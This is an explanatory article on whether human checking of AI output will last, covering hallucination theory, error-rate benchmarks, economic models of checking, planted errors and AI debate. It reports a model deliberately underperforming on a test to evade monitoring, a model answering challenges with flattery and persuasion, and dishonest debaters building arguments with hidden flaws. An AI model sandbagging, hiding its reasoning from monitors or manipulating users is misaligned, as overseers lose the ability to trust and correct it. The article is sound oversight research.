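# Human Checking of AI Output: Lasting Safeguard or Temporary Stage Before Superintelligence

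## The argument that AI's mistakes keep people checking

A large language model is a program that learns statistical patterns from a huge body of text and uses them to write new text in response to requests. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, as do AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks with many steps and little human direction. All of these systems make mistakes. The best-known kind is the hallucination, which is false or invented content presented as fact, such as a court case that never took place or a book that nobody wrote.

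Because of these mistakes, developers and employers ask people to verify, or check, what AI produces. This means finding out whether an output is correct and fit for use before relying on it. A system whose work a person must review or approve is said to have a "human in the loop". Some people regard human checking as a lasting safeguard. Others expect it to end once AI becomes reliable, or at the latest once it becomes superintelligent, meaning far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. A stranger view is that the mistakes themselves protect people for as long as AI keeps making them.

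### Levy's case for hallucinations

The technology writer Steven Levy took that position in a WIRED column of January 5, 2024. Georgia Tech's notice of *In Defense of AI Hallucinations* (2024) sums up his thesis: hallucinations deserve some celebration, as prompts for human creativity and as "a barrier to machines taking over". The part about the barrier goes roughly like this:

1. Chatbots produce falsehoods, so people cannot trust them and must check their facts.
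2. Checking keeps people in touch with reality, because they have to go and look at the sources.
3. Checking also keeps people in work, because somebody has to do it.
4. Developers will eventually make the systems reliable.
5. People will then stop looking, and will become spectators of work they used to do.

Levy had lawyers and judges in mind, among others. The argument is much gloomier than the column's title, since its last two steps imply that the benefits of the earlier ones will end. The errors give only temporary protection, and how long it lasts depends on how long the errors persist and whether people actually check in the meantime.

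### Whether the errors can be eliminated

In the column, Santosh Vempala, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, said developers cannot eliminate hallucinations, but Amin Ahmad of Vectara, a company that measures hallucinations, said developers can.

Vempala had a theorem behind him. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, considered facts that no rule can predict, like what a particular person had for lunch last Tuesday. Some of these facts turn up many times in the text a model learns from, and others exactly once. If a large share turn up only once, then a great many similar facts probably missed the training text altogether. (Alan Turing used the same reasoning to estimate how much of a population a sample has missed.)

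Now take a model that is calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match real frequencies, as a forecaster's do when it rains on 30% of the days to which she gave a 30% chance. Such a model has to give unseen facts about as much total probability as they have in real writing. But nothing in the training text separates the true unseen statements from the false ones, and the false ones are far more numerous. So nearly all of that probability lands on falsehoods. Leaving out the symbols, the bound is:

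*hallucination rate ≥ share of facts that appear exactly once − miscalibration − two correction terms*

The correction terms are small when the training text is large and false statements far outnumber true ones. If half of all posts about people's lunches describe a lunch that appears nowhere else, a calibrated model should invent about half of the lunches it describes. Better hardware or cleaner data would not prevent this. Kalai and Vempala expected even an ideal "super-intelligent" model to hallucinate if its goal were predictive accuracy.

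The theorem covers less than the paper's title suggests, though. It gives no statistical reason for a model to get arithmetic wrong. Real book and article titles tend to appear in many places, so the theorem also sets no minimum rate for fabricated references, which are probably the error most people have heard of. It also describes a model fresh from pretraining, the stage in which the model learns to predict text. Later training can reduce hallucination while making the model less calibrated, and Kalai and Vempala warned readers against concluding that hallucination is inevitable.

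By September 2025 Vempala had co-authored a paper closer to Ahmad's view. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) states that hallucinations are inevitable "only for base models", which are models that have only been pretrained. It gives the counterexample of a system that uses a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and outputs "I don't know" to everything else. Such a system never hallucinates, but it is of little use for most of what people ask.

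Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, made that trade-off precise. They define innovation as the probability a model gives to statements outside its training data, and they prove that innovation and hallucination almost coincide: a model that hallucinates must innovate, and a model that innovates will, with high probability, hallucinate. One earlier bound weakened as the training text grew, which left some hope that enough data would solve the problem. Das and Srivastava removed that dependence, so more data alone will not solve it. Their setting assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. That assumption fits facts such as what someone ate for lunch or when they were born, but not sums or mathematical proofs, where a system can work out something new and get it right.

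A model that answers every question about arbitrary facts will get some of them wrong, but it can avoid these errors by declining to answer often enough. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers don't build models that do this because of how models are tested. Most benchmarks give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance, so a model that always answers outscores one that abstains when unsure. On SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, even though o4-mini got more than three quarters of the questions wrong and GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often abstained.

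They also tested a simple remedy on four leading models of late 2025, in which the model generates two answers, compares them, and abstains if they conflict. Errors fell on all four models, but so did the number of correct answers, which makes the remedy look bad on a leaderboard. They propose that each question state the penalty for a wrong answer, so that abstaining can score better than guessing. If they are right about the incentives, how long Levy's reprieve lasts depends partly on the people who design the tests.

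### Error rates in late 2026

The hallucination rates Levy gave, 3% to 27% depending on the model, are out of date. They came from Vectara's test of how often a model adds false content when it summarises a document. By April 2025 the best model on Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* had a rate of 0.7%, and Vectara has since replaced the test with a harder one.

AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, is a better guide to the present. The original version has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, drawn from academic and industry sources (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025, *AA-Omniscience*). Its net score runs from −100 to 100. Right answers raise the score, wrong answers lower it, and declining to answer leaves it unchanged. When Artificial Analysis (2025) published the first results that November, the best models scored only slightly above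 zero, so they were wrong nearly as often as they were right.

Artificial Analysis released a revised version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, in October 2026, without the questions that had become too easy. The leading model, Claude Fable 5.2, answers 79% of questions correctly and has a net score of 67. The difference implies that it answers about 12% of questions wrongly and declines, or only partly answers, the remaining 9% or so. When it does not have the right answer, it therefore gives a wrong one more than half the time. Artificial Analysis calls this share the hallucination rate. Google's Gemini 4 models do much better on it, with the best of them at only 4%. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model by current standards, is third at 8%. A low hallucination rate can mean that a model often declines to answer, and is little indication of how much the model knows.

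These questions are deliberately hard, so 12% overstates how often an ordinary user meets an error. The figures for everyday use are older. OpenAI measured its GPT-5 generation on real ChatGPT traffic with web browsing on, and found at least one major factual error in 4.8% of responses from gpt-5-thinking, compared with 22% for the earlier o3. OpenAI later used an AI grader with web access to find errors, and rated GPT-5.2 Thinking level with its predecessors or slightly better. At 4.8%, a person would meet a major error about once in every 21 responses, which is rare enough to forget about but frequent enough to hurt someone who relies on the answers all day.

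### What the argument takes for granted

Persistent errors protect people only if four other conditions hold. People have to notice that the system is unreliable, and respond by checking its output rather than ignoring the problem or giving up on the tool. They have to be able to find the errors. Finally, somebody has to reward them for checking, or at least not penalise them for the time it takes.

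None of these is safe to assume. Stein's *When the Machine Is Usually Right*, an essay that credits three AI tools as co-writers, describes an office worker who asks an AI assistant whether a contract clause is enforceable. A notice on the screen warns that the tool makes mistakes. The worker skims the confident answer and its citations, then sends an email based on it. The worker knows that chatbots err but has no sign that this particular answer is wrong. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* similarly says that the remaining errors come in polished, assured language, and that readers miss a plausible false citation where they would catch an absurd one.

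Finding errors takes knowledge that many users lack. In Prospect's *Why I am glad artificial intelligence "hallucinates"*, a university teacher ran essay questions through ChatGPT and was impressed at first, then spotted misleading generalisations and invented citations. The teacher had set the questions and knew the subject. Stein points out that someone without that background may not know what a good answer looks like, and may never learn that anything went wrong. Challenging the system is not a reliable substitute for this knowledge. Axios reports a Harvard study in which Boston Consulting Group consultants challenged answers they believed were wrong, and the model responded with flattery and other persuasion techniques.

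Checking can bring little reward because it can use up the hours that the tool saved. Axios also cites a March 2026 paper on service workers who did not validate AI-generated content, mainly because nobody was paying attention to the errors.

Checking catches an error only if all four premises hold. Suppose, for illustration, that each holds four times out of five, independently of the others. All four then hold only about 41% of the time, so most errors get through.

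People's checking habits also change as the technology improves. In Levy's account, people stop checking once the systems are reliable. Stein expects them to stop sooner, when the systems are right most of the time, because after a run of good answers people conclude that checking is a waste of effort. Researchers use the term automation complacency for monitoring a machine less because it is usually right. A related failure, automation bias, is accepting a machine's wrong advice, or missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. If Stein is right, people will stop checking while the systems still make many errors, and those errors will keep people checking for less time than Levy's account implies.

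### Facts, reasoning, actions and goals

Levy's argument and the error rates above both concern facts, which a person can check against a source. Checking reasoning is different because the person has to judge whether the steps support the conclusion, and a conclusion can be correct even when the steps are bad.

When an AI takes actions, a check may be of little use if it comes too late, such as after money has left the account. Early agents dealt with this by stopping at set points. Axios' *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now* describes a demonstration of OpenAI's Operator, which booked restaurants and bought concert tickets but handed control back to the user for passwords and payment details.

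A system's goal is the hardest thing to check, because the system may be pursuing what the person wanted or something that has only resembled it so far. One method is to read the reasoning a model writes before it answers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is better behaved than the previous model, and that its written reasoning is also less likely to contain incriminating information. When testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on a test without being detected.

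People who have seen a year of accurate dates and citations from AI may also worry less about an AI agent's actions and goals, although factual accuracy is hardly any evidence about either.

### Three ways checking can end

Levy's last step, in which people stop looking, could describe three quite different situations.

People can stop checking AI output through neglect, even when it still contains errors they would find if they looked. Stein's office worker already neglects to check.

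Checking can become impossible even while AI still makes mistakes. The work may be too long, produced too quickly, or too far beyond what any person understands for even a careful, motivated expert to find the errors. A superintelligent system would presumably produce a lot of work like this. A user without legal training may already be unable to find the errors in a page of legal analysis.

Checking could also end because it no longer improves the result. The human-in-the-loop promise depends on humans deciding better than AI, which Axios says "isn't always true". Past some point, a reviewer who overrules the system may introduce more errors than they remove. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, seems to have had this sort of ending in mind when he tied the advice in New Kerala's *Use ChatGPT as second opinion, not primary source* to the period before the system is "provably more reliable than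 a human expert".

The right response differs in each case. Neglect calls for better incentives, and impossibility calls for new methods of checking or limits on what people let the systems do. If checking no longer helps, there is a fair argument for stopping it, at least where only accuracy matters. The three cases are easy to confuse because a reviewer may approve everything in any of them, but tests can tell them apart. If reviewers start catching errors once somebody pays them to look, the problem was neglect. If well-paid experts with plenty of time still miss known errors, the work has become too hard for them to check. If the AI does as well alone as it does with a diligent reviewer, checking no longer improves accuracy.

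## Models of when checking is worth the effort

Checking an AI's draft takes time, and that time is wasted when the draft is correct. As errors become rarer, the effort of checking eventually outweighs the harm it would prevent. The error rate at which this happens is called the break-even error rate. Several simple models describe where this rate lies and what happens when the person who checks is not the person who suffers from the errors.

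### Searching for an error

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, treats checking as a search, using mathematics that goes back to a US Navy report of 1946. An AI writes a draft that contains an error with probability *p*, and a worker looks through the draft for *V* minutes. If there is an error, it takes *κ* (kappa) minutes on average to find. Each further minute of looking is as likely to turn it up as the one before, provided it hasn't turned up already. Then:

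*chance of finding an error that is there = 1 − e^(−V/κ)*

Here e is the constant 2.718. When κ is 5, the worker finds 63% of errors in five minutes, 86% in ten and 95% in fifteen. Later minutes add less because they matter only if the earlier ones missed the error.

An error that the worker finds takes *R* minutes to repair. One that the worker misses goes out with the finished work and costs *c* minutes to deal with later, so catching it saves c − R minutes. The first minute of checking finds an error with probability of about p/κ, and therefore saves about p(c − R)/κ minutes on average. It is worth spending only if that comes to more than one minute, which means that p has to be higher than

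*break-even error rate: p₀ = κ / (c − R)*

Above that rate, the worker should carry on until another minute of looking would save only a minute. After V minutes the chance that an error is still waiting in the draft has shrunk by a factor of e^(−V/κ), and solving for the stopping point gives

*best checking time: V = κ × ln(p / p₀)*

where ln is the natural logarithm. Lijo's example has κ = 5, R = 10 and c = 600, so a missed error costs ten hours to unwind. The break-even rate is then 5/590, or about 0.85%.

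| AI's error rate | Best checking time | Share of errors caught | Error rate after checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 92% | 0.85% |
| 5% | 8.9 minutes | 83% | 0.85% |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 15% | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | none | none | 0.5% |

### Faster, but not cleaner

The last column of the table shows that recipients get just as many errors when the AI's error rate falls from 10% to 1%, although the worker saves eleven and a half minutes per draft. This is because the worker stops checking once the remaining risk falls to 0.85%, whatever the starting rate, and a better AI only lets the worker reach that point sooner. The finished work has fewer errors only when the AI's own error rate is below 0.85%, and at that level the worker doesn't check at all.

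Making errors easier to find is another way to get cleaner work. If linked sources or automatic tests halved κ to 2.5 minutes, the break-even rate and the number of errors that get through would also halve.

The exact figures depend on the search curve. Lijo's curve is a common choice, and *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) uses it for a worker who has to review every output. With other curves, the logarithmic rule fails and the final error rate doesn't stay constant. Lijo also assumes that the worker searches for a fixed time, even after finding an error. If the worker stops at the first error instead, a better AI makes the finished work slightly worse, with 0.60% of drafts going out wrong when the AI errs 30% of the time and 0.84% when it errs 2% of the time.

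For any search curve, a worker who trusts the AI too much checks no more than one who judges it correctly, and lets through at least as many errors. In the example, a worker who believes the AI is ten times more reliable than it is saves about 12 minutes per draft at first, but loses 33.5 minutes overall once the extra errors come back. A worker who believes the AI is ten times worse than it is loses only 7 minutes, so it is better to be too suspicious than too trusting.

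Spending less time on each draft may not reduce the total time spent checking. Naito (2026) points out in *Flow-by-Flow* that reviewers' workload is the number of outputs multiplied by the time each one takes, so it can grow even as the AI becomes more accurate.

### When it is safe to stop

A worker should stop checking when p falls below p₀, but someone has to estimate p by auditing drafts. It takes 352 audits without an error to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.85%, because an AI with an error rate of exactly 0.85% would produce that many correct drafts in a row only 5% of the time. The number of error-free audits needed is roughly three divided by the break-even rate. A short run of correct drafts is poor evidence, because an AI that errs 5% of the time will produce twenty correct drafts in a row more than a third of the time. The 352 audits also cover only one kind of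 task, and the count presumably has to start again whenever the developer replaces the AI.

When errors do great harm, checking is worthwhile even at error rates that sound negligible. Suppose a missed error loses a million minutes, or about eight years of one person's working time. With κ and R as before, the break-even error rate is one in 200,000. An AI that errs once in a thousand drafts would still justify about 26 minutes of checking per draft, and stopping would require about 600,000 clean audits. No office will do that many, so a good track record is never enough to end checking at these stakes.

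The break-even rate also rises with κ. If the work in Lijo's original example were so difficult that the worker needed 500 minutes on average to find an error, the break-even rate would be 85%. Checking wouldn't be worth the effort even if most of the drafts were wrong, and it would make more sense to do the job by hand. So under this formula, checking can stop being worthwhile either because the AI is reliable or because its work is too hard to check. As AI takes on larger jobs, c and κ will probably both rise, and whether checking stays worthwhile depends on which rises faster.

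### A test on AI reviewers

Lijo tested part of the model on AI systems that check other AI systems. Claude Haiku 5.5 drafted short financial briefs, each with nine figures about three companies, and Lijo planted a wrong figure in some of them. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed the drafts and could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time. Its instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each error that got through as 600 minutes. Checking all nine figures therefore counted as 27 minutes, which was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of the briefs contained an error.

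When given the true error rate, Sonnet checked more at higher rates, as the model predicts, though not gradually. In 96% of reviews it looked up either every line or none. At an error rate of 2% it checked nothing about three times in four, and at 10% or higher it always checked every line.

In another part of the test, Lijo told Sonnet that the error rate was 3% when it was actually 30%. Sonnet then made about seven fewer lookups per brief, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it knew the true rate. Sonnet corrected the error every time it looked at a line that exposed it, so wrong figures got through only when it hadn't looked at such a line. Lijo also added a warning to treat the 3% as unverified. In 26 of the 40 reviews with this warning, Sonnet remarked that the rate was unverified and then checked nothing.

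This is decent evidence that too much trust leads to faster and worse work, at least for one AI reviewer. It is not direct evidence about people, who are rarely told how much each mistake will count against them and may not calculate whether checking is worth the effort even when they are. It also doesn't test the claim that a better AI leaves the final error rate unchanged, because nine lookups always found the error, whereas in the model even a long search can miss one.

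### When someone else pays for the errors

In Lijo's model, the worker treats all the time lost to a missed error as their own loss, but often most of it falls on other people. If the worker loses only 60 of the 600 minutes, and colleagues or customers lose the rest, the worker's personal break-even rate is 5/(60 − 10), or 10%. With an AI that errs 10% of the time, the employer would want 12.3 minutes of checking per draft, but the worker has no selfish reason to do any. If the worker's share is less than 10 minutes, they are better off ignoring even an error they have noticed, because fixing it takes 10 minutes.

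Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, study this conflict without assuming that anybody misjudges the AI. In their numerical example, the worker gets a task right 75% of the time and the AI 65%. Success is worth 14 units more than failure to the worker and 26 units more to the institution. A worker who is bad at spotting AI errors, and who would spend 3 units of effort on the task, saves that effort by handing it to the AI unchecked. The worker's expected loss from the lower success rate is only 1.4 units, so the worker delegates. The institution's expected loss is 2.6 units, and it gets back only 0.9 because it bears 30% of the burden of the worker's effort. In the basic model, a worker either does the whole task or delegates all of it, so a slight improvement in the AI can move someone from doing the work to delegating it without checking the output.

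In *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026) compared making users liable for an AI's errors with making its developer liable. They found that user liability can be desirable only if it leads users to monitor the system.

### The contracting paradox

An employer usually can't see how carefully someone has checked an AI's work, and has to judge by whether the final result is right. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School argue that this gets harder as AI improves, because when the AI is nearly always right, a reviewer who approves everything looks almost as good as a careful one. Paying for correct results then gives people hardly any reason to be careful, unless the pay is very high. They call this the human-AI contracting paradox.

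Knowledge at Wharton lists three ways a rational firm might respond, even if careful people working with the AI would produce the best results. It could delay adopting the better AI, rely on the AI alone and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable AI to keep reviewers engaged. The last idea isn't entirely new. Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn’t Necessarily the Best AI* describes earlier theoretical work by the economist Susan Athey and her co-authors in which a better AI can hurt a firm because people put in less effort. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested a similar model with 181 professional recruiters.

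Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove how quickly the pay has to rise. Their simplest case needs only a little algebra. A reviewer chooses an effort between 0 and 1, which is also the chance of catching an error if there is one. The effort costs the reviewer half its square, so each extra bit of care costs more than the last. The employer pays a fixed reward for every correct output. An output is correct if the AI was right or if the reviewer fixed it, which happens with probability 1 − p + p × effort. A little more effort therefore earns p × reward per unit, and costs an amount equal to the effort already made. The reviewer stops where the two balance:

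*effort = p × reward*

To keep the reviewer's effort at 0.5, the reward has to be 5 when the AI errs 10% of the time, 50 when it errs 1% of the time, and 500 when it errs 0.1% of the time. That effort costs the reviewer 0.125 in each case. At the 0.1% error rate, the employer pays 500 for that effort, almost always when the AI's answer was already right.

The same formula shows why a firm might want a worse AI. With the reward fixed at 9 and an AI that errs 10% of the time, the reviewer's effort is 0.9 and 1% of the final outputs are wrong. If the firm switches to an AI that errs only 5% of the time, effort drops to 0.45 and 2.75% of the final outputs are wrong. The final error rate returns to 1% only when the AI's own error rate falls to about 1.1%. In this example, improvements beyond that point leave the firm better off than it was at the start, but each earlier improvement either raises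 the final error rate or doesn't lower it enough to undo the increase.

The theorems apply more generally, to any reviewer for whom each additional unit of effort is more burdensome and catches fewer extra errors than the last. If pay is linear in the number of correct outputs and the reviewer cares only about average pay, the expected payment must be at least C/p, where p is the error rate and C is a constant that depends on how much effort the employer wants. Every tenfold fall in the error rate therefore raises this minimum tenfold.

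The second theorem covers every pay rule that depends only on which outputs are correct, including random spot checks, bonuses for high accuracy, and comparisons between reviewers. The required pay still grows without limit as p approaches zero. When errors are rare, even perfect care raises accuracy only slightly, so pay has to rise ever more steeply as accuracy approaches 100%. But the required pay can grow much more slowly than 1/p. For a reviewer who cares only about average pay, it grows with the logarithm of 1/p, so it only triples as the error rate falls from 10% to 0.1%.

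The proof of this second result covers only a single pay rule that has to keep working at every error rate. A firm might keep pay within bounds by writing a new rule for each new AI, for example by paying a bonus only to reviewers whose final work is clearly more accurate than the AI's own. But much of the cost would then move from pay to grading. To tell a reviewer with 99.5% accuracy from one who approves everything and gets 99%, the firm would have to grade something like 2,000 outputs per reviewer, and somebody would have to know the right answers.

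Keeping people careful is easier when the AI fails in predictable places. If all of its errors fall within a recognisable tenth of its tasks, the error rate there is ten times the average. The reward needed to keep people careful on those tasks is then only a tenth as large, and nobody has to check the rest. Cachon also recommends making inspection quicker and easier, according to Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*. More sophisticated bonuses improved results in the experiment behind *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), but people completed fewer tasks.

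### Planted errors

Yin and colleagues' own solution is to put known errors into the work on purpose. On a small random share of tasks, which they call ρ (rho), the employer replaces the AI's answer with a wrong one and pays a bonus if the reviewer corrects it. The reviewer doesn't know which tasks these are. In the simple case above,

*effort = ρ × bonus*

The checker's effort no longer depends on the AI's own error rate. If the employer plants errors in 5% of tasks and pays 10 for each one corrected, effort is 0.5 whether the AI errs once in ten tasks or once in a million. The bonuses cost an average of 0.25 per task, since half of the planted errors earn one. To produce the same effort when the AI erred 0.1% of the time, the reward for correct outputs had to be 500 per task.

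Random spot checks mostly land on outputs that the AI got right, so a careless reviewer usually passes them. Planting an error ensures that there is a mistake for the reviewer to find.

Yin and colleagues estimate that their full method would cut the cost of collecting data by about 80% in one application and 70% in another. However, the reviewers in these experiments were simulated and behaved as the model predicts. The best place to find out whether real people do the same is an industry that has used planted errors for decades.

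### False guns in airport baggage

Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (June 2000) reported that the US Federal Aviation Administration was introducing baggage scanners that would insert pictures of guns and other threats into the X-ray images. Officials hoped this would make security staff more diligent. Many airports now use the technique, called threat image projection. A screener who sees something suspicious presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the item was fake. If it was, the screener checks the bag again with the fake image removed.

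Real bombs and guns are extremely rare in hand luggage, so paying screeners for correct decisions would run into the contracting paradox, because someone who waved every bag through would be right nearly all the time. The fakes typically appear in 1% to 4% of bags. At many European airports, screeners who miss too many fakes must retrain and pass a test before returning to work. Some airports also reward or penalise screeners according to their scores.

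*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) examined whether airport screeners' scores on fake threat images predict how well they detect real prohibited items. The data covered four years at a European airport, with 1.2 million fakes shown to 728 screeners. The airport had also run nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners' scores on the fakes predicted how well they did in these tests. An earlier study had found a link in one dataset and none in another, so this much larger sample is useful.

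Scoring one person takes many fakes, though. About 100 were enough for a reliability of 0.7, on a scale where 1 means that chance plays no part in the score. With fakes in 2.9% of bags, a person would have to check about 3,400 bags to see that many. Psychologists recommend a reliability of at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, for decisions that affect an individual's job. By the formula that Buser and colleagues used, reaching 0.8 would take about 170 fakes, and reaching 0.9 about 390.

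The airport data are good evidence that planted errors can measure how well people check, but weaker evidence that they make people check better, because the study did not compare these screeners with others who worked without fakes.

### Keeping planted errors realistic

Planted errors motivate less checking if reviewers can recognise them. A reviewer who can tell at a glance that a task is genuine has no bonus to earn on it, so the model predicts no effort. Imperfect recognition does less harm, because effort falls only in proportion to the reviewer's estimate of the chance that an ordinary task contains a planted error.

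Airports have not fully solved this problem, even though guns are familiar objects. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of the fake images. After correcting for how the images were chosen, the researchers found that 34% contained a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a weapon that passed through the heel of a shoe or a gun lying on top of a small purse. The figure was 65% for fakes among loose items in a tray but 8% for fakes inside bags. Screeners may learn to look for these flaws rather than for weapons. But the raters had just had an hour's lesson on what to look for, and when asked for a general impression, they judged only 14% of the images artificial.

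AI errors are harder to imitate because they change with every new system. One way for an employer to plant errors, Yin and colleagues suggest, is to alter correct answers. This is easy to do in bulk, but the altered answers may not resemble the AI's own mistakes. Small differences in how an error is made can affect how often it is caught. In Lijo's test, Sonnet caught 89% of the errors made by copying a figure from another company, which left a duplicate in the brief, compared with 44% to 67% of the other kinds. Lijo had planned to compare the planted errors with Haiku's natural ones, but Haiku made none in 140 briefs.

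The other source is real mistakes that people have already found and corrected. These are authentic, but they become scarce just when the employer needs them. If an AI errs once in a thousand tasks, someone has to carefully check about a thousand outputs to find one new example. An older AI's mistakes are easier to find, but they may be cruder.

Yin and colleagues reply that a planted error need not perfectly imitate a real one if finding either takes the same careful reading. That seems right for proofreading, where a person who reads every sentence closely will notice other problems too. The reply is less convincing when different errors require different checks. A reviewer who has learned that the planted errors are wrong numbers will check the numbers and may never ask whether the argument makes sense.

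The stock of corrected mistakes is also biased, because it contains only mistakes that somebody caught, and more effort won't remove that bias. If an AI begins to make errors that no reviewer can recognise, none of them will enter the stock, and reviewers could keep earning bonuses for catching the old kinds of error while missing the new kind.

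## Theory of how a weaker checker can judge a stronger system

People can often confirm an answer that they could not have found. Suppose someone has to write 8,633 as the product of two smaller whole numbers. Trying the primes in order takes 24 divisions to find a factor, but checking a suggested answer of 89 × 97 takes one multiplication. The gap widens quickly as the numbers grow. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, imagines multiplying two 1,000-digit primes and asking someone to recover them. Checking the answer takes a split second, but finding it is practically impossible. Wei gives Sudoku as another example in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*.

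Multiplying the factors checks the answer regardless of who found them or how. No superintelligent system, however persuasive, could make 87 × 99 equal 8,633. If people could check everything they wanted from AI this way, human checking could last indefinitely.

Computer scientists study such checks through a class of problems called NP. It contains the yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Within NP, the class P contains the questions that a computer can answer in polynomial time without being given a proof. Most computer scientists believe that some NP questions are outside P, which would mean that finding an answer can be much harder than checking it.

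For problems in NP, a short proof is guaranteed to exist only when the answer is "yes". A filled-in grid proves that a sudoku has a solution, but nobody knows a similarly short way to prove that a very large sudoku has none.

### Questioning a more powerful prover

A checker can go further by asking questions. In an interactive proof, a weak checker questions a powerful prover it does not trust. The checker should accept true claims and, with high probability, reject false ones.

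A textbook example uses networks of numbered dots with lines between them. One network is a ring of six dots and the other is two separate triangles. Both have six dots and six lines, with two lines at every dot. The prover claims that the networks are different, meaning that no renumbering of the dots turns one into the other. Anyone can see that here, but it can be much harder with thousands of dots. One round goes like this:

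1. The checker secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the networks.
2. The checker renumbers its dots at random and sends the prover the new list of lines.
3. The prover names the network that it thinks the checker chose.
4. The checker compares this answer with the coin toss.

If the networks are different, a powerful enough prover can always tell which one the list came from. If they are the same apart from the numbering, the list could equally well have come from either, so even a prover with unlimited computing power is right only half the time. A false claim survives 20 rounds less than once in a million attempts. The checker only has to toss coins and shuffle numbers, and never needs to work out whether the networks match.

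A 1992 theorem, IP = PSPACE, describes how far this method can go. The problems whose answers a polynomial-time checker can verify by questioning a single prover (IP) are exactly those that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory (PSPACE). Solving them may take an astronomical amount of time. They include perfect play in many board games, as long as the number of moves is limited.

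The proof turns a computation into polynomials, which the checker tests at random values. Two different polynomials of degree *d* agree at no more than *d* values, so testing at a random value from a large enough range will almost certainly expose a false polynomial.

To set up those polynomials, though, the checker needs an exact description of the computation, and no such description exists for human judgement. If part of the question is whether a careful lawyer would accept a clause, the checker can ask a lawyer but cannot express the lawyer's judgement as a polynomial. Computer scientists would treat the lawyer as a black box, meaning something that gives answers without revealing how it reaches them. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) points out that IP = PSPACE is false for computations that consult a black box.

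### Debate between two AI systems

One way round this is to add a second AI system. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed that two systems take turns making short statements about a question, after which a person decides which gave the most true and useful information. Developers would train each system to win.

Suppose the question is how many primes there are below 100. The correct answer is 25, but the first debater, Alice, claims 26. She has to break this down, so she says there are 15 primes below 50 and 11 from 50 to 99. The second debater, Bob, knows there are only 10 in the upper half, so he challenges that figure. Alice now claims 6 primes from 50 to 74 and 5 from 75 to 99, and Bob challenges the 5. Within seven splits she is defending a claim about a single number, perhaps that 91 is prime. The judge works out that 91 is 7 × 13, and Bob wins.

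The judge only had to add small numbers and check whether a single number was prime. For the primes below a billion, about 30 splits would be enough. If Alice had told the truth at the start, Bob would have had nothing to challenge.

Each extra turn in a debate lets the judge settle harder questions. A judge working alone can solve problems in P, and a judge who checks one AI's answer can solve problems in NP. With two turns, Alice has to find a statement that Bob has no good reply to. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, perfect play settles every problem in PSPACE. Unlike IP = PSPACE, this result holds even when the judge is a black box.

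The judge may not have to read much either. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol in which Alice writes down the result of every elementary step in a calculation and Bob points to one he disputes. The judge reads Bob's pointer, the result of that step and its two inputs. For a calculation with a billion steps, that is about 33 bits, or roughly four letters of ordinary text.

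Irving and colleagues' case depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they say needs testing in each setting. Their theorem leaves this claim untested because it assumes both debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob can always tell which half of Alice's range contains the lie.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described what they called the obfuscated arguments problem, which arises because real AI systems have limited computing power. A dishonest debater can build an argument that both sides know is flawed, but in which neither can find the flaw.

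*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates obfuscation with an example about factoring. Alice takes the product of two enormous secret primes and claims that it is itself prime. She divides the range of possible factors into intervals and says that none of them contains a factor. Bob knows this is false, because a quick test shows that the number is not prime without revealing its factors. But to win he has to say which interval contains a factor, which is practically impossible to work out. If he guesses, Alice divides the interval again.

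A judge can't side with Bob whenever he says there must be a mistake somewhere, because a dishonest Bob could say the same about a correct argument that is long and complicated. If an argument has a thousand steps and one error, checking one step at random has a one in a thousand chance of exposing the error. Otherwise, the argument looks the same as a correct one. Barnes and Christiano found that people debating physics problems could produce arguments of this kind, so the problem also occurs outside cryptography.

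### Repairs to debate

The 2023 paper on doubly-efficient debate describes a method in which one AI writes out its whole argument in steps that a person could check. A second AI points to a step it claims is wrong, and the human judge examines only that step. An honest debater needs only polynomial computing power to win, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the argument is.

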